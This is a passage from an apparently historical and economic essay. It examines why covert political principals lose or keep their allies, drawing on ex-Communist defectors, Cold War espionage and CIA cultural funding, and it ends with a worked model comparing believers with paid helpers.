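| Victor Gollancz | Winter of 1939–40 | May 1940, within months; a full book in March 1941 |
| Arthur Koestler | 1938 | A novel in 1940; *The God That Failed* in 1949, eleven years later |
| Whittaker Chambers | April 1938 | August 1948, more than ten years later |
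| Elizabeth Bentley | Autumn of 1945 | July 1948, almost three years later |

Münzenberg should have been the most dangerous of them to the Comintern. He was a brilliant publicist who had built its best-known fronts and knew who had paid for them. The Comintern had pushed him aside by 1937, and he had refused to return to Moscow. Gruber, in *Willi Münzenberg*, treats the Nazi-Soviet pact as the end of his gradual awakening to what Comintern politics was like. On 22 September 1939, five days after the Red Army entered Poland, Münzenberg addressed Stalin in his own weekly, *Die Zukunft*, and called him the traitor.

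Very few people could act on this. Münzenberg was writing in German, in Paris, for exiles whom the French government was starting to intern as enemy aliens. He died in June 1940 while fleeing the German advance, and nobody has established whether his death was suicide or murder. He left no memoir of how the committees had worked. His partner, Babette Gross, published a biography of him in 1967.

Gollancz had a much better audience. When he published *The Betrayal of the Left* on 3 March 1941, his readers had spent years buying Communist books on his recommendation. The book criticized the party's *revolutionary defeatism*, the doctrine that workers should welcome their own government's defeat in an imperialist war. It was especially critical of the People's Convention, a large meeting that Communists had organized in London that January. D. N. Pritt, the lawyer who had chaired the Reichstag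 fire inquiry, was one of the convention's leading figures, so the party had kept some of its most useful sponsors.

Gollancz had no Comintern secrets to publish in *The Betrayal of the Left*, but he could make his case without them because anyone who had kept back issues of the Daily Worker could check what the party had said about the war. He had probably hurt the party more the year before, when he stopped being a reliable outlet for its writers. Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than sixteen weeks after the book came out, and the Communists dropped the policy it had attacked.

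The most famous book by former believers, *The God That Failed*, had nothing to do with the immediate quarrel over the pact. Richard Crossman, a Labour member of Parliament, put it together in 1949 from essays by Koestler, Ignazio Silone, Richard Wright, André Gide, Louis Fischer and Stephen Spender. According to the Helen Suzman Foundation's short piece on the book, also titled *The God That Failed*, the first three had been party members for some time, and the others only briefly or not at all. The Italian party expelled Silone in 1931, Gide published his criticisms of the Soviet Union in 1936, and Wright did not leave the party until the 1940s. Koestler had resigned before the pact, though he wrote that it finally ended his attachment to the Soviet Union.

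Fischer, for whom the pact was decisive, used "Kronstadt" to mean the moment when a supporter decides to oppose the movement openly. The term refers to the naval base where, in March 1921, the Bolsheviks crushed a revolt by sailors who had risen in the name of Soviet power. Before reaching their Kronstadt, he wrote, people could doubt the cause or even reject it privately and still refuse to attack it. He said that he had gone many years without a Kronstadt of his own. During those years he had lost some or all of his belief in the Soviet Union but did not openly oppose it.

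Reason's *Rose-Colored Glasses* judges the book one of the most influential anti-communist works. This may be right, but nobody measured what readers thought before and after reading it. By 1949 the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the blockade of Berlin had already turned much of Western opinion against Stalin. The historian Frances Stonor Saunders also describes in *Who Paid the Piper?* (1999) how British and American government agencies promoted the book abroad, help that Münzenberg had not received in 1939.

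### Chambers and Bentley

Chambers had passed government documents to Soviet military intelligence in Washington until April 1938, when he fled with his family. He hid some of the last documents in case he needed to protect himself. The Nazi-Soviet pact gave him a reason to tell what he knew, because he feared that anything Moscow learned in Washington might reach Berlin. On 2 September 1939, the day after Germany invaded Poland, a journalist took him to see Adolf Berle, an assistant secretary of state. Chambers named several officials, among them Alger Hiss of the State Department.

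Berle took notes, but the government did almost nothing with them. The FBI did not interview Chambers until 1942 or get Berle's notes until 1943. In 1945 Hiss went to Yalta with President Roosevelt and then ran the conference that founded the United Nations.

The officials had some excuse. Chambers was afraid of prosecution and did not mention the documents he had hidden. Berle later remembered him describing a study group of sympathizers, which was much less alarming than a spy ring. From 1941 the Soviet Union was also an ally, and few people in Washington wanted to pursue an old accusation against it.

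In August 1948 Chambers repeated his charges before the House Un-American Activities Committee, and that autumn he produced the documents. It was too late to prosecute anyone for spying done in the 1930s, so the government charged Hiss with perjury, and a jury convicted him in January 1950. Hiss maintained his innocence until he died, but most historians of Soviet espionage now believe Chambers. His disclosures did great political damage to American Communists, and to liberals who had never been Communists, but they came ten years after the ring he had served was active.

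Elizabeth Bentley did her damage much faster. A cover cause, the American League Against War and Fascism, had helped to recruit her to the party in 1935. By the early 1940s she was collecting information from officials in Washington for Soviet intelligence. In November 1945 she gave the FBI dozens of names. Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, warned Moscow, which told its officers to drop the sources she knew. Within weeks her disclosures had shut down much of what remained of Soviet spying in Washington, before the public had heard of her.

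The warning also meant that the FBI caught nobody in the act. Bentley had brought no documents, and when she testified publicly in July 1948, many people dismissed her as a fantasist. The committee called Chambers largely to back up her story. None of the officials she named went to prison for espionage. In 1995 the American government published Soviet cables that its codebreakers had read in the 1940s, and the cables supported much of what she had said.

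Bentley's case does not fit well with the idea that a hidden principal should worry most about betrayed idealists. She stayed through the Nazi-Soviet pact without obvious trouble. Her lover, Jacob Golos, had also been her Soviet contact, and after he died in 1943 other officers took her sources away from her. In *Red Spy Queen* (2002), her biographer Kathryn Olmsted gives more weight to fear and resentment than to a change of political belief in explaining Bentley's defection. Bentley could do so much harm because Soviet intelligence had thought she was loyal and trusted her with secrets.

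### Deutscher's objection

Koestler claimed that former Communists were the only people on the anti-Communist side who knew what the conflict was about. Deutscher (1950), reviewing *The God That Failed* in *The Ex-Communist's Conscience*, answered that they knew least of all. He thought most ex-Communist writers, except Silone, had lived on the literary edge of the party and had never seen the real movement from inside.

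Deutscher also doubted that ex-Communists could think calmly about communism. He called the typical ex-Communist writer "an inverted Stalinist", who still saw the world in black and white but had swapped the colors. Such writers began by defending socialism against Moscow and often ended by attacking socialism itself. Deutscher compared them to Wordsworth and Coleridge, who had welcomed the French Revolution but came to fear it so much that Coleridge condemned a bill against cruelty to animals as Jacobin. He could also cite Koestler, himself an ex-Communist, who had admitted that irony, anger and shame kept intruding when he tried to recall how the party had once felt to him.

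Deutscher was a former Communist too. The Polish party had expelled him in 1932, officially for exaggerating the danger of Nazism, and he remained a Marxist. His history gave him some authority on the subject, but also a reason to insist that a person could reject Stalin without joining the other side.

His criticism is stronger against the large theories these writers built on their experience than against their reports of what they had seen. Koestler did not need to understand the Soviet state to describe how Münzenberg's office in Paris recruited a sponsor. A man on the literary edge of the party was also well placed to observe fronts, since much of their work there was recruiting writers. The editorial note introducing Decter's *Great Deception*, a later article on American Communism, goes further, saying that few writers except former Communists are qualified to explain the movement's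 inner workings.

Hannah Arendt and her husband, Heinrich Blücher, disagreed in a similar way about Chambers's memoir, *Witness* (1952). Commonweal quotes a letter in which Blücher, who had fought beside German revolutionaries as a young man, told her that the allegations were undoubtedly correct and that Chambers had been forced to become an informer. Arendt did not think he had been forced. In an essay of March 1953, she distinguished *former* Communists, for whom the party had become part of their past, from *ex-Communists* like Chambers, who still organized their lives around it and fought it with its own methods. A reader could believe the accusations against everyone named in *Witness* and still reject its prediction that the final conflict would be between Communists and ex-Communists.

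Some ex-Communists also ended up serving a second hidden principal. Koestler was a leading speaker at the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which met in Berlin in June 1950. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, who attended, complained that it was a political demonstration and would have lost some of its sponsors if the organizers had said so. The World Socialist Movement's *The Sterility and Futility of Ex-Communist “Intellectuals”* quoted him with approval that summer. Neither Trevor-Roper nor the World Socialist Movement knew that the CIA was secretly paying for the congress, which became public only in the 1960s.

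### Why others kept quiet

In the early 1950s, a former member who wanted to criticize the Communist Party had to consider that congressional committees expected witnesses to name the people they had known. In *Rogers v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled that a woman who had admitted she had been the party's treasurer in Denver could no longer claim the right against self-incrimination when asked who now had her records. Someone willing to describe her own mistakes but not to endanger her friends was therefore safer refusing to discuss the party at all.

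Immigrants risked more. Commonweal notes that the government was threatening to strip naturalized citizens of their citizenship, and that Arendt had been a citizen for only two years when she published her essay. An employer might not care that a former member had left, so even people with nothing to hide from the law had good reason not to mention their past membership.

Former comrades despised informers, and new allies were not always welcoming. Koestler complained that liberals looked at the zealous ex-Communist as they would at a defrocked priest who took a girl to a dance. A defector who expected a poor reception from both sides could easily decide not to talk about the movement they had left.

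The same pressure pushed other people into testifying, which could save their careers or even give them new ones. In 1953 Chet Holifield, a Democratic congressman, asked what rewards professional ex-Communist witnesses were getting. Two years later Harvey Matusow, a former Communist whom the government had paid to testify, published a book confessing that he had lied about many of the people he accused. Once the public knew that the government paid some witnesses and threatened others, it had an obvious reason to discount them all, including the truthful ones. The campaign against Communism probably increased the amount of testimony but made each piece less convincing.

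Most people who left the party in 1939 also seem to have gone quietly, if Stolberg's informant was even roughly right about the numbers. Speaking out against the party was popular and fairly safe at the time, so fear of the committees cannot explain their silence.

### After June 1941

The German invasion of the Soviet Union restored much of what the Communists had lost, and their parties grew again despite everything Gollancz, Krivitsky and Münzenberg had published. The defectors' arguments about the pact were as good as they had been in 1940, but the Red Army was now doing most of the fighting against Hitler, and people who wanted him defeated had little wish to hear those arguments.

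Orwell discovered how far this had gone in 1944, when he tried to publish *Animal Farm*, his satire on the Russian Revolution. One London publisher turned it down after an official at the Ministry of Information advised against it. Historians have since identified the official as Peter Smollett, a Soviet agent. But Gollancz had refused the book first, telling Orwell he could not possibly publish a general attack of that kind. Gollancz had quarrelled with the Communists because they opposed the war, and by then they had supported it for nearly three years.

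## Paid and knowing collaborators compared with believers

A principal that fears its believers will defect if they feel betrayed could hire people who never believed. Someone paid to hand out leaflets can keep doing it when the text changes, and someone who always knew that the cause was a pretext will not feel deceived. Listeners are likely to discount an advocate they know is paid, but he might still be worth having if his pay or cynicism removed the risk that he would defect.

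### What belief is worth to an employer

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and incentives with motivated agents*, studied workers who care about the purpose of their work, as many teachers and nurses do. In a simple version of their model, a principal gains an amount π if a project succeeds and pays the worker a bonus b for success, but cannot observe how hard she works. A worker who shares the organization's mission also values success itself, by an amount θ. Her effort sets the chance of success. Each additional bit of effort is harder for her than the last, and she chooses effort b + θ. The principal's expected gain is then (π − b)(b + θ), which is largest when b = (π − θ)/2.

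As an invented example, suppose success is worth 0.8 to the principal. The best bonus to offer a worker who cares nothing for the mission is 0.4, and he succeeds 40 percent of the time. The principal can offer a believer with a θ of 0.4 a bonus of 0.2, and she succeeds 60 percent of the time.

If the mission changes so that her θ falls to zero, she succeeds only 20 percent of the time on her old bonus, while the hired man performs as before. The principal can double her bonus, but it is then paying the ordinary price for an ordinary employee. Besley and Ghatak similarly concluded that choosing workers who share an organization's mission saves money on incentives but can also make the organization resist change.

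In this model, the worst a disappointed worker can do is stop trying. A real disappointed worker can also go to a newspaper or the police, and so can a paid collaborator.

### Commitment in armed groups

The British volunteers in the Spanish Civil War fought for almost nothing. Their official pay was ten pesetas a day, roughly £1 a week, paid irregularly in a currency they could not exchange. Some still had private reasons for going. Albert Smith owed money to moneylenders, and Patrick Coffey wanted to provide for his wife and children. But Abramson and Qiu (2025) found in *A cause to fight* that the more ideologically committed men gave up more income to enlist, fought harder and took on riskier tasks.

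In a 2023 draft, Abramson and Qiu used Communist Party membership as their sign of commitment. They found that just under half of the British Battalion belonged to the party, and that members were less likely than non-members to desert and more likely to die in action. Once the British government began enforcing a law against joining foreign wars, the risk of prosecution also deterred party members from enlisting less than it deterred others.

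The party ran the recruiting, so its members may have stayed partly because comrades from home were watching. Commanders also gave them the more dangerous jobs, which would raise their death rate however hard they fought. These men did not have to choose between the party and the cause, because Communists were organizing the fight against Franco. A volunteer devoted to either had the same reason to remain at the front.

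Leaders usually can't see how committed a recruit is. In *Inside Rebellion*, Weinstein distinguishes *investors*, who will accept hardship now for distant goals, from *consumers*, who want quick rewards. A poor movement exposes recruits to danger and can offer them little except promises, so it mostly attracts investors, and Weinstein calls it an *activist* rebellion. A movement with a drug trade or a rich foreign patron can pay people at once, so it draws mainly consumers and becomes an *opportunistic* rebellion. In an earlier article, *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment*, he called this effect of wealth a rebel "resource curse".

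Weinstein compared four groups in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru, and interviewed nearly two hundred combatants and civilians. Uganda's National Resistance Army, which relied on ethnic ties, punished soldiers who mistreated villagers. Renamo in Mozambique had a foreign patron, and its fighters robbed, raped and mutilated people. In Peru, the main organization of the Shining Path, a Maoist group, killed many people but strictly controlled whom it killed. Its regional committee in a coca-growing valley, however, lived off the drug trade and became notorious for indiscipline. Leaders of opportunistic groups have to tolerate such behavior or their fighters will leave.

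Like the rich patron, a hidden principal with state funding can recruit quickly but will attract many people who do the work badly. Activist groups, however, depend on shared norms, and Weinstein thinks a shock that damages those norms can push them into opportunism, from which they rarely recover. A reversal of the line could be such a shock. But his evidence concerns violence against civilians, not defection, and some of Renamo's recruits were abducted boys, who did not stay for pay.

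Secret organizations also face the problem that supervision creates evidence. In February 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, e-mailed a cell in Yemen to complain about its accounts. The cell had received $22,301 and spent 45 percent of it on salaries, while al-Zawahiri and his colleagues were on half pay. The recipient quit, according to Shapiro and Siegel in *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations*.

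Shapiro's *Terrorist Organizations' Vulnerabilities and Inefficiencies* explains why less committed people tend to collect in the middle ranks of terrorist groups. True believers volunteer for dangerous missions and get killed. Moving money is safer, so it appeals to people who would refuse to plant a bomb. Of 33 financiers and logisticians who dropped out of the global jihadist movement between 2001 and 2003, only one had been killed. Courts sentenced about 40 percent of the captured local leaders in Shapiro's sample to death or life in prison, but only 8 percent of the support staff.

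Leaders can audit these middlemen, pay them by results, punish the dishonest ones or bind them to other members through personal ties. Audits and payment by results require records and messages that the police may find. A punished middleman may go to the police. Personal ties give middlemen more to lose by cheating, but they also mean that one arrest exposes more people.

Two members of al-Qaeda's African network testified for the American government after the embassy bombings of 1998. Jamal al-Fadl stole from the organization, was caught, and approached the Americans to save himself and his family. According to Shapiro and Siegel, L'Houssaine Kherchtou testified because his superiors' embezzlement appalled him. By his own testimony, he also resented al-Qaeda's refusal to give him $500 for his wife's caesarean, and it is hard to say whether he resented this as a believer or as an employee.

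Believers can be difficult to direct even when the line has not changed, because they have opinions about the cause that a hired gunman would not. Shapiro (2008), in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, describes how the leader of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian Islamist group, ordered one of its regional commands in 1999 to send fighters to the island of Ambon. The command's members held back for months because they thought the conflict there was between locals and migrants and had little to do with religion. In 2004 another commander refused to give men and explosives to a colleague who wanted to attack American targets, because the two understood jihad differently.

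### Americans who spied

Spies who know whom they serve can show whether knowledge and money keep people reliable over many years. Katherine Herbig, a researcher for the US Defense Department, compiled public information on Americans involved in espionage since 1947. Her starting date leaves out most of the believers who spied for Moscow in the 1930s and during the Second World War, including Chambers and Bentley. By the 1980s money was the most common motive. John Walker, a Navy warrant officer, sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames offered his services that year and took about $2.5 million.

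Money became less important after 1990. In *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), Herbig found that more than half of the offenders since then had acted solely out of divided loyalties, meaning an attachment to another country or cause. About 80 percent had received no payment.

Some of those unpaid spies had wanted money. Brian Regan, who worked at the agency that runs American spy satellites, drafted a letter asking Saddam Hussein for $13 million, and the FBI arrested him in 2001 before he had sold anything. "Divided loyalties" also covers both people who felt attached to the country where they were born and people who held a political doctrine, and a foreign government is unlikely to lose the first kind by changing its ideology. Herbig could only count people whom the authorities had identified, so her figures are weak evidence of which motive makes a spy last longest.

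Individual cases show that pay does not guarantee loyalty. Walker recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman, and paid him more than $300,000. In 1984 Whitworth wrote anonymously to the FBI and offered to expose the ring in return for immunity. He lost his nerve, but Walker's former wife reported Walker later that year. After his arrest, Walker testified against Whitworth as part of a deal that got a lighter sentence for his son, whom he had also recruited.

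Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about as long as Walker spied for Moscow, and took little money beyond her expenses. She objected to American policy in Latin America. Cuba never gave her reason to think it had joined the other side, so her belief remained useful to it until the FBI arrested her in 2001. She also had no unexplained wealth to attract attention, whereas Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house.

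### The Cambridge spies and Goronwy Rees

Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross in the 1930s, after they had studied at Cambridge. They knew they were working for Moscow or for the Communist movement it led, and they hated fascism. None of them broke with Moscow over the Nazi-Soviet pact of August 1939.

The pact did trouble them. Genrikh Borovik, who had access to Soviet files for *The Philby Files* (1994), describes Philby asking his contact what would now become of the united struggle against fascism. But Philby and the others went on to pass secrets to Moscow for years.

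The five's loyalty during the Nazi-Soviet pact is less impressive than it sounds. Moscow closed its London station in early 1940 and was out of touch with most of the group for much of that year, so nobody was asking them for secrets when passing secrets might have felt most like helping Hitler's partner. By June 1941 Britain and the Soviet Union were on the same side. The five also had no safe way to resign, since a public explanation would have been a confession.

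Goronwy Rees, a Welsh writer and fellow of an Oxford college, did break with the Comintern. In his memoir, *A Chapter of Accidents* (1972), he recalled that in the late 1930s Burgess said he was working for the Comintern, asked Rees to help and named Blunt as another agent. Rees passed on political talk from Oxford. When the pact was announced, Burgess defended it, and Rees told him he wanted nothing more to do with the Comintern.

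Rees was a knowing collaborator, but Moscow still lost him. He knew that Burgess worked for the Comintern but thought that its work was opposing Hitler. A cynic would have known that Moscow might bargain this aim away. Philby seems to have cared about opposing fascism too, but he was committed to the Soviet Union as the place where the revolution would survive, and he could defend the Nazi-Soviet pact on those grounds.

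Rees had also done far less for Moscow than the other five, so he had less to justify and less to fear from leaving. His case alone is not enough to tell whether he left for that reason or because his beliefs differed from theirs.

Rees broke quietly and told the authorities nothing until 1951, when Burgess and Maclean disappeared on their way to Moscow. He then gave Blunt's name to MI5, the British security service, but Blunt denied everything and did not confess until 1964. In 1956 Rees told his story anonymously in a Sunday newspaper, and he lost his post as head of a Welsh university college in the scandal that followed. Burgess had seen the danger Rees posed much earlier. *The Crown Jewels* (1998), by Nigel West and Oleg Tsarev, draws on Soviet files to report that Burgess proposed killing Rees in 1943 and that his handlers rejected the idea.

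That same year Moscow began to suspect that the five were British plants, partly because their material seemed too good to be true. It was difficult to distinguish men who took such risks for so little money from men whom British intelligence had told to pretend to be believers. Weinstein's rebel leaders have the same trouble judging recruits. In this case, Moscow's caution led it to doubt some of the best agents it ever had.

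### When the CIA's money came out

The Congress for Cultural Freedom, which the CIA secretly funded, was the closest Western counterpart to Münzenberg's committees. It paid for conferences, concerts and magazines that opposed Soviet communism, mostly from a liberal or socialist point of view. Michael Josselson, who ran its Paris office, was a CIA officer. The poet Stephen Spender, who contributed to *The God That Failed*, co-edited the Congress's London magazine, *Encounter*, from 1953.

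In April 1966, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had supported the Congress. Spender, his fellow editor Melvin Lasky and a former editor, Irving Kristol, wrote to the paper that they knew of no such support for *Encounter*. In May 1967, Thomas Braden, a retired CIA official, wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the agency had placed one agent in the Congress and that another had become an editor of *Encounter*. Spender resigned, as did Frank Kermode, the literary critic then editing the magazine with Lasky.

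People who knew about the money mostly defended it. According to Kermode, Lasky admitted that he had known for some time. Lasky stayed and edited the magazine for more than twenty years. Josselson took responsibility and gave up his post, but didn't renounce what he had done. The diplomat George Kennan, who had helped design American covert operations in the late 1940s, thought the fuss was unjustified. He wrote that the United States had no ministry of culture and the CIA had tried to fill the gap.

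The exposure did not involve a reversal, because the Congress opposed Soviet censorship in 1967 just as it had in 1950. The Soviet government had recently given its critics another reason to object by sending the writers Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel to labor camps. Spender left because people he trusted had lied to him and he had repeated their assurances to others, not because anyone had asked him to endorse the sentences. He went on working for the Congress's cause, and five years later he helped to found *Index on Censorship*, a magazine that published banned writers from the Soviet bloc and elsewhere.

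A principal that has not changed its line can therefore still lose sincere allies when they find out who it is, but what they do next may harm it much less. A Communist who left the party in 1939 because she opposed Hitler had a reason to fight it. Spender had no reason to start helping the Soviet Union, and much of his later work served an aim that the CIA shared.

The comparison between those who knew and those who did not is weaker than it looks, because the CIA chose whom to tell. Officers presumably confided in people who seemed likely to approve, but not in anyone who might resign. Those who knew may therefore have stayed because of the same views that led officers to tell them.

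It is also hard to say who did not know. For years there had been rumors that the American government funded the Congress. Spender had asked Julius Fleischmann, whose foundation passed the money along, and Fleischmann had assured him that the rumors were false. In *Who Paid the Piper?*, Frances Stonor Saunders is skeptical of many of the denials. Hugh Wilford's *The Mighty Wurlitzer* (2008) puts more emphasis on how the CIA's clients used its money for their own purposes. Both accounts are compatible with an editor who had suspicions but chose to stop asking.

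Even if the Congress had stayed the same, political circumstances had changed. In 1950, secret American help against Stalin had seemed acceptable to many liberals who by 1967 were marching against the Vietnam War. Some who felt betrayed that spring were probably reacting to their changed view of the United States as well as to the secrecy.

The organization survived under a new name with money from the Ford Foundation, but it never regained its influence and closed in 1979. Josselson had kept Spender sincere by deceiving him, and Spender left because of that deception.

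### Paid, sincere and allegedly unwitting

Spender drew a salary from *Encounter* but was, by his own account, sincere and unwitting. A recent American indictment describes people in a similar position who were paid far more.

In September 2024 federal prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly putting nearly $10 million into an American company that published political videos. Prosecutors did not name the company, but journalists identified it as Tenet Media, based in Tennessee, which employed several well-known conservative commentators. According to the indictment, Tenet's founders knew their backers were Russian but told two of the commentators that the money came from Eduard Grigoriann, a fictitious wealthy European banker. One of the two had a contract to make four videos a week for $400,000 a month, plus a $100,000 signing bonus.

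Prosecutors say that commentator asked for information about Grigoriann, received an invented profile, and then objected that it mentioned "social justice". He seems to have been checking whether the investor shared his politics, and he missed that the investor was fictitious. People who care about a cause may check a stranger for signs of opposition to it and overlook other warning signs.

The commentators already held the opinions they expressed, and those who spoke publicly after the indictment called themselves victims and said nobody had controlled their content. RT may not have needed to control it, because it could choose people who were already critical of American support for Ukraine, among other things, and pay to expand their audience. In Besley and Ghatak's model, such people would need little pay for the work itself. The large fees presumably reflected what they could earn elsewhere,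 and may also have discouraged questions.

Prosecutors did describe some direct steering. In early 2024 one of the RT employees wanted the company to post a video of a well-known American commentator visiting a Russian supermarket. A producer complained privately that it felt like "overt shilling", then agreed to post it. He had noticed the slant but apparently did not know the source of the request, which puts him between an unwitting ally and a knowing one.

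Tenet shut down almost immediately after the indictment. The commentators had their own audiences and could disown the company without losing their livelihoods, so their very high salaries had not made them dependent on it. The indictment did not charge the commentators or the founders, and no trial has tested the allegations because the two defendants are apparently in Russia.

### Saboteurs hired online

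European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian services then used strangers much more, often finding them on the messaging app Telegram, and paid them for single acts of arson, vandalism or surveillance. These recruits are very close to pure consumers in Weinstein's sense. Several of their cases reached court in 2025.

Dylan Earl, a small-time drug dealer from the English Midlands, agreed online to work for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. In March 2024 he arranged a fire at a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine, including satellite equipment. The fire caused about £1 million of damage. His handler complained that Earl had acted without approval and said this made it impossible to pay him. Earl pleaded guilty, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

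Earl knew whom he was serving, but the men who lit the fire may not have. He had recruited them through an intermediary. Prosecutors charged them with arson, but charged Earl under the National Security Act as well. One of the men filmed the attack on his phone, which gave the police excellent evidence. Professional agents would be very unlikely to do this, but they would not work for a few thousand pounds.

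If Lithuanian prosecutors are right, a Ukrainian teenager knew even less about his employers' plans. They said he planted an incendiary device in an IKEA store in Vilnius in May 2024 for a promised €10,000 and a used BMW, and that Russian military intelligence was behind the plot. A Lithuanian court convicted him in November 2025.

The worst cases come from Ukraine. In March 2025 a bomb killed a 17-year-old boy and badly injured a 15-year-old in Ivano-Frankivsk. Ukraine's security service said that Russian handlers had recruited the boys through Telegram and detonated the bomb remotely while they were carrying it. The service is fighting Russia and has good reason to publicize the story as a warning to other teenagers, but if the account is true, the handlers tried to kill their own helpers, who might otherwise have talked.

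Arrest seems to be the most common end to these careers, but it is less common than it appears, because recruits whose sabotage is mistaken for an accident, such as a fire blamed on faulty wiring, never enter the record. Some known recruits have also got away. After an explosion damaged a railway line between Warsaw and Lublin in November 2025, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said two Ukrainians working for Russia had done it and had already crossed into Belarus.

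A handler can accept poor work from such people because he loses little when one of them fails. Earl could identify an account name on Telegram and hand over his messages, but he had never met anyone who could lead the police to Moscow. This arrangement works well enough for burning a warehouse, but it would be nearly useless for persuading anyone, because a stranger hired for an evening has no reputation with the audience.

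### How each kind fails

Pure cynics are hard to find in the record, since few people admit to having been cynical. Boris Morros, a music director at Paramount Pictures, comes fairly close. In the 1930s he helped a Soviet intelligence officer pose as a studio employee. During the war, Soviet intelligence arranged for a wealthy American sympathizer to invest $130,000 in his music company. Morros had relatives in the Soviet Union and a business to finance, and he seems to have had little interest in communism.

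The pact meant nothing to him, and he went on serving Moscow through it. But when the FBI confronted him in 1947, it could threaten or offer him more than Soviet intelligence could, and he changed sides. He spent ten years reporting on people who trusted him, and his information helped send several of them to prison. A cynic will accept any change of line, but he will also betray his employer as soon as his advantage shifts.

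Relying on paid or cynical helpers instead of believers therefore replaces one risk with others. Believers may leave when the work no longer serves its purpose. Paid helpers can leave for more money or cheat on the job, and after an arrest they have a strong reason to bargain with what they know. Whitworth and al-Fadl both turned to the authorities even though the cause they served had not changed.

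These failures also differ in their timing. Paid helpers usually fail one at a time, because each has his own debts, arrests and quarrels over money. A principal with a hundred of them can expect to lose some every year and replace them. A reversal gives every believer the same reason to leave at the same time, and potential recruits will have heard about it. Cynics can cause no trouble for years, but they may also leave together once they see that their employer is losing.

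## A worked model of the choice between kinds of ally

Believers are cheap and persuasive, but paid helpers seldom care what the line is, so a principal choosing between them has to consider how often it expects to change the line. A small model can make the comparison exact. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured anything like them for the Comintern.

### The formula

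Suppose that in each period, say a year, an ally produces influence worth v to the principal and costs it w in pay and upkeep. In each period, the line reverses with probability r. If it does, the ally defects with probability d, does damage D once, and never works for the principal again. The chance of losing the ally in each period is rd, and the expected damage is rdD.

The principal also cares less about later periods than about the present one, so it multiplies the next period's value by a discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, something worth 100 in the next period is worth 90 now.

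Let V be what the ally is worth from today onward. This is the expected gain in the current period, plus the discounted value of still having the ally in the next one:

V = v − w − rdD + δ(1 − rd)V

V appears on both sides because an ally who is still there next year is worth exactly as much then as now. Solving for V gives:

V = (v − w − rdD) / (1 − δ(1 − rd))

Defection lowers V because the damage reduces the numerator and the loss of the ally's future work increases the denominator.

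| Kind of ally | Influence (v) | Cost (w) | Chance of defecting after a reversal (d) | Damage (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-committed | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 100 |
| Organization-committed | 7 | 2 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Paid | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 20 |

The cause-committed ally volunteers and is the most persuasive. The organization-committed member persuades less well, and he needs an office and perhaps a salary. He would do as much damage as the cause-committed ally if he left, but he rarely leaves. Paid helpers have the least influence, and the principal tells them little that they could reveal.

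With δ at 0.9, the three allies have these values:

| Chance of a reversal in each period | Cause-committed | Organization-committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55.1 | 43.1 | 27.8 |
| 10% | 26.0 | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| 30% | −30.5 | 15.7 | 18.9 |

The first figure assumes a 5 percent chance of a reversal. The principal then has a 3 percent chance of losing the cause-committed ally in each period and expects damage of 3. The numerator is 10 − 3 = 7, the denominator is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.127, and 7 divided by 0.127 is 55.1.

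The best choice changes twice as reversals become more likely. The cause-committed ally and the organization-committed member are worth the same when

(10 − 60r) / (0.1 + 0.54r) = (5 − 10r) / (0.1 + 0.09r)

Multiplying this out gives 0.5 = 6.8r, so r is about 7.4 percent, or one reversal every thirteen or fourteen years. The second switch is from the organization-committed member to the paid helper. They are equally likely to defect, so their fractions have the same denominator and only the numerators need comparing. Setting 5 − 10r equal to 3 − 2r gives r = 25 percent, and above that the paid helper is worth more. By then the cause-committed ally is worse than no ally, since her value falls below zero once r passes about 17 percent.

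The Popular Front lasted four years before the Comintern dropped it. One reversal cannot establish a rate, but a principal that expected another reversal every four years would be at the second switching point, and on these numbers it should not have recruited idealists.

### How much the answer depends on the numbers

That conclusion depends heavily on how much harm defectors do. If cause-committed defectors did 50 in damage instead of 100, the first switching point would rise from 7.4 to about 14.7 percent. Halving their chance of defecting, with damage still at 100, would raise it further, to about 20.4 percent, because the principal would also keep more of their future work.

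D is an average over everyone who leaves, including people who just stop coming to meetings. Most of those who left the Communist parties seem to have gone quietly. If only one in ten departing believers, of either kind, did damage of 100 and the rest did none, D would be 10 for both, and the principal should prefer cause-committed allies until the chance of a reversal reached about 22 percent. The case against recruiting them therefore depends on the few who do great damage, and a principal might do better to keep secrets from its idealists than to replace them.

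The table also overstates the value of paid helpers, because the model includes only defections that follow a reversal. People who steal, inform or bargain after an arrest usually do so for other reasons. If each paid helper also had a 5 percent chance per period of failing in one of these ways, with the same damage of 20, his value at a 5 percent chance of reversal would drop from 27.8 to about 13. The second switching point would move from 25 to about 41 percent.

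The formula doesn't measure how strongly an ally believes. Stronger belief would probably raise d for the cause-committed ally and lower it for the party loyalist, so a principal that recruited the most fervent people would get some of its best allies and some of its worst.

### When everyone has the same reason to leave

The formula gives the value of a single ally, but a reversal affects all of them at once. If the principal has a hundred cause-committed allies and the chance of a reversal is 5 percent per period, it loses three allies per period on average. That average comes from losing none in nineteen periods out of twenty and about sixty in the other. Those sixty do damage of 6,000, which equals the value of the whole group's influence over six periods.

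If the damage simply adds up and the principal can survive the bad year, this doesn't change the average, and a hundred allies are worth a hundred times V. But a front that needs forty-five people to keep its branches open will close when only forty are left. The damage also may not simply add up. The sixtieth person to tell a newspaper the same story adds very little, but a second witness who confirms the first, as Chambers did for Bentley, can do more harm than the two would separately.

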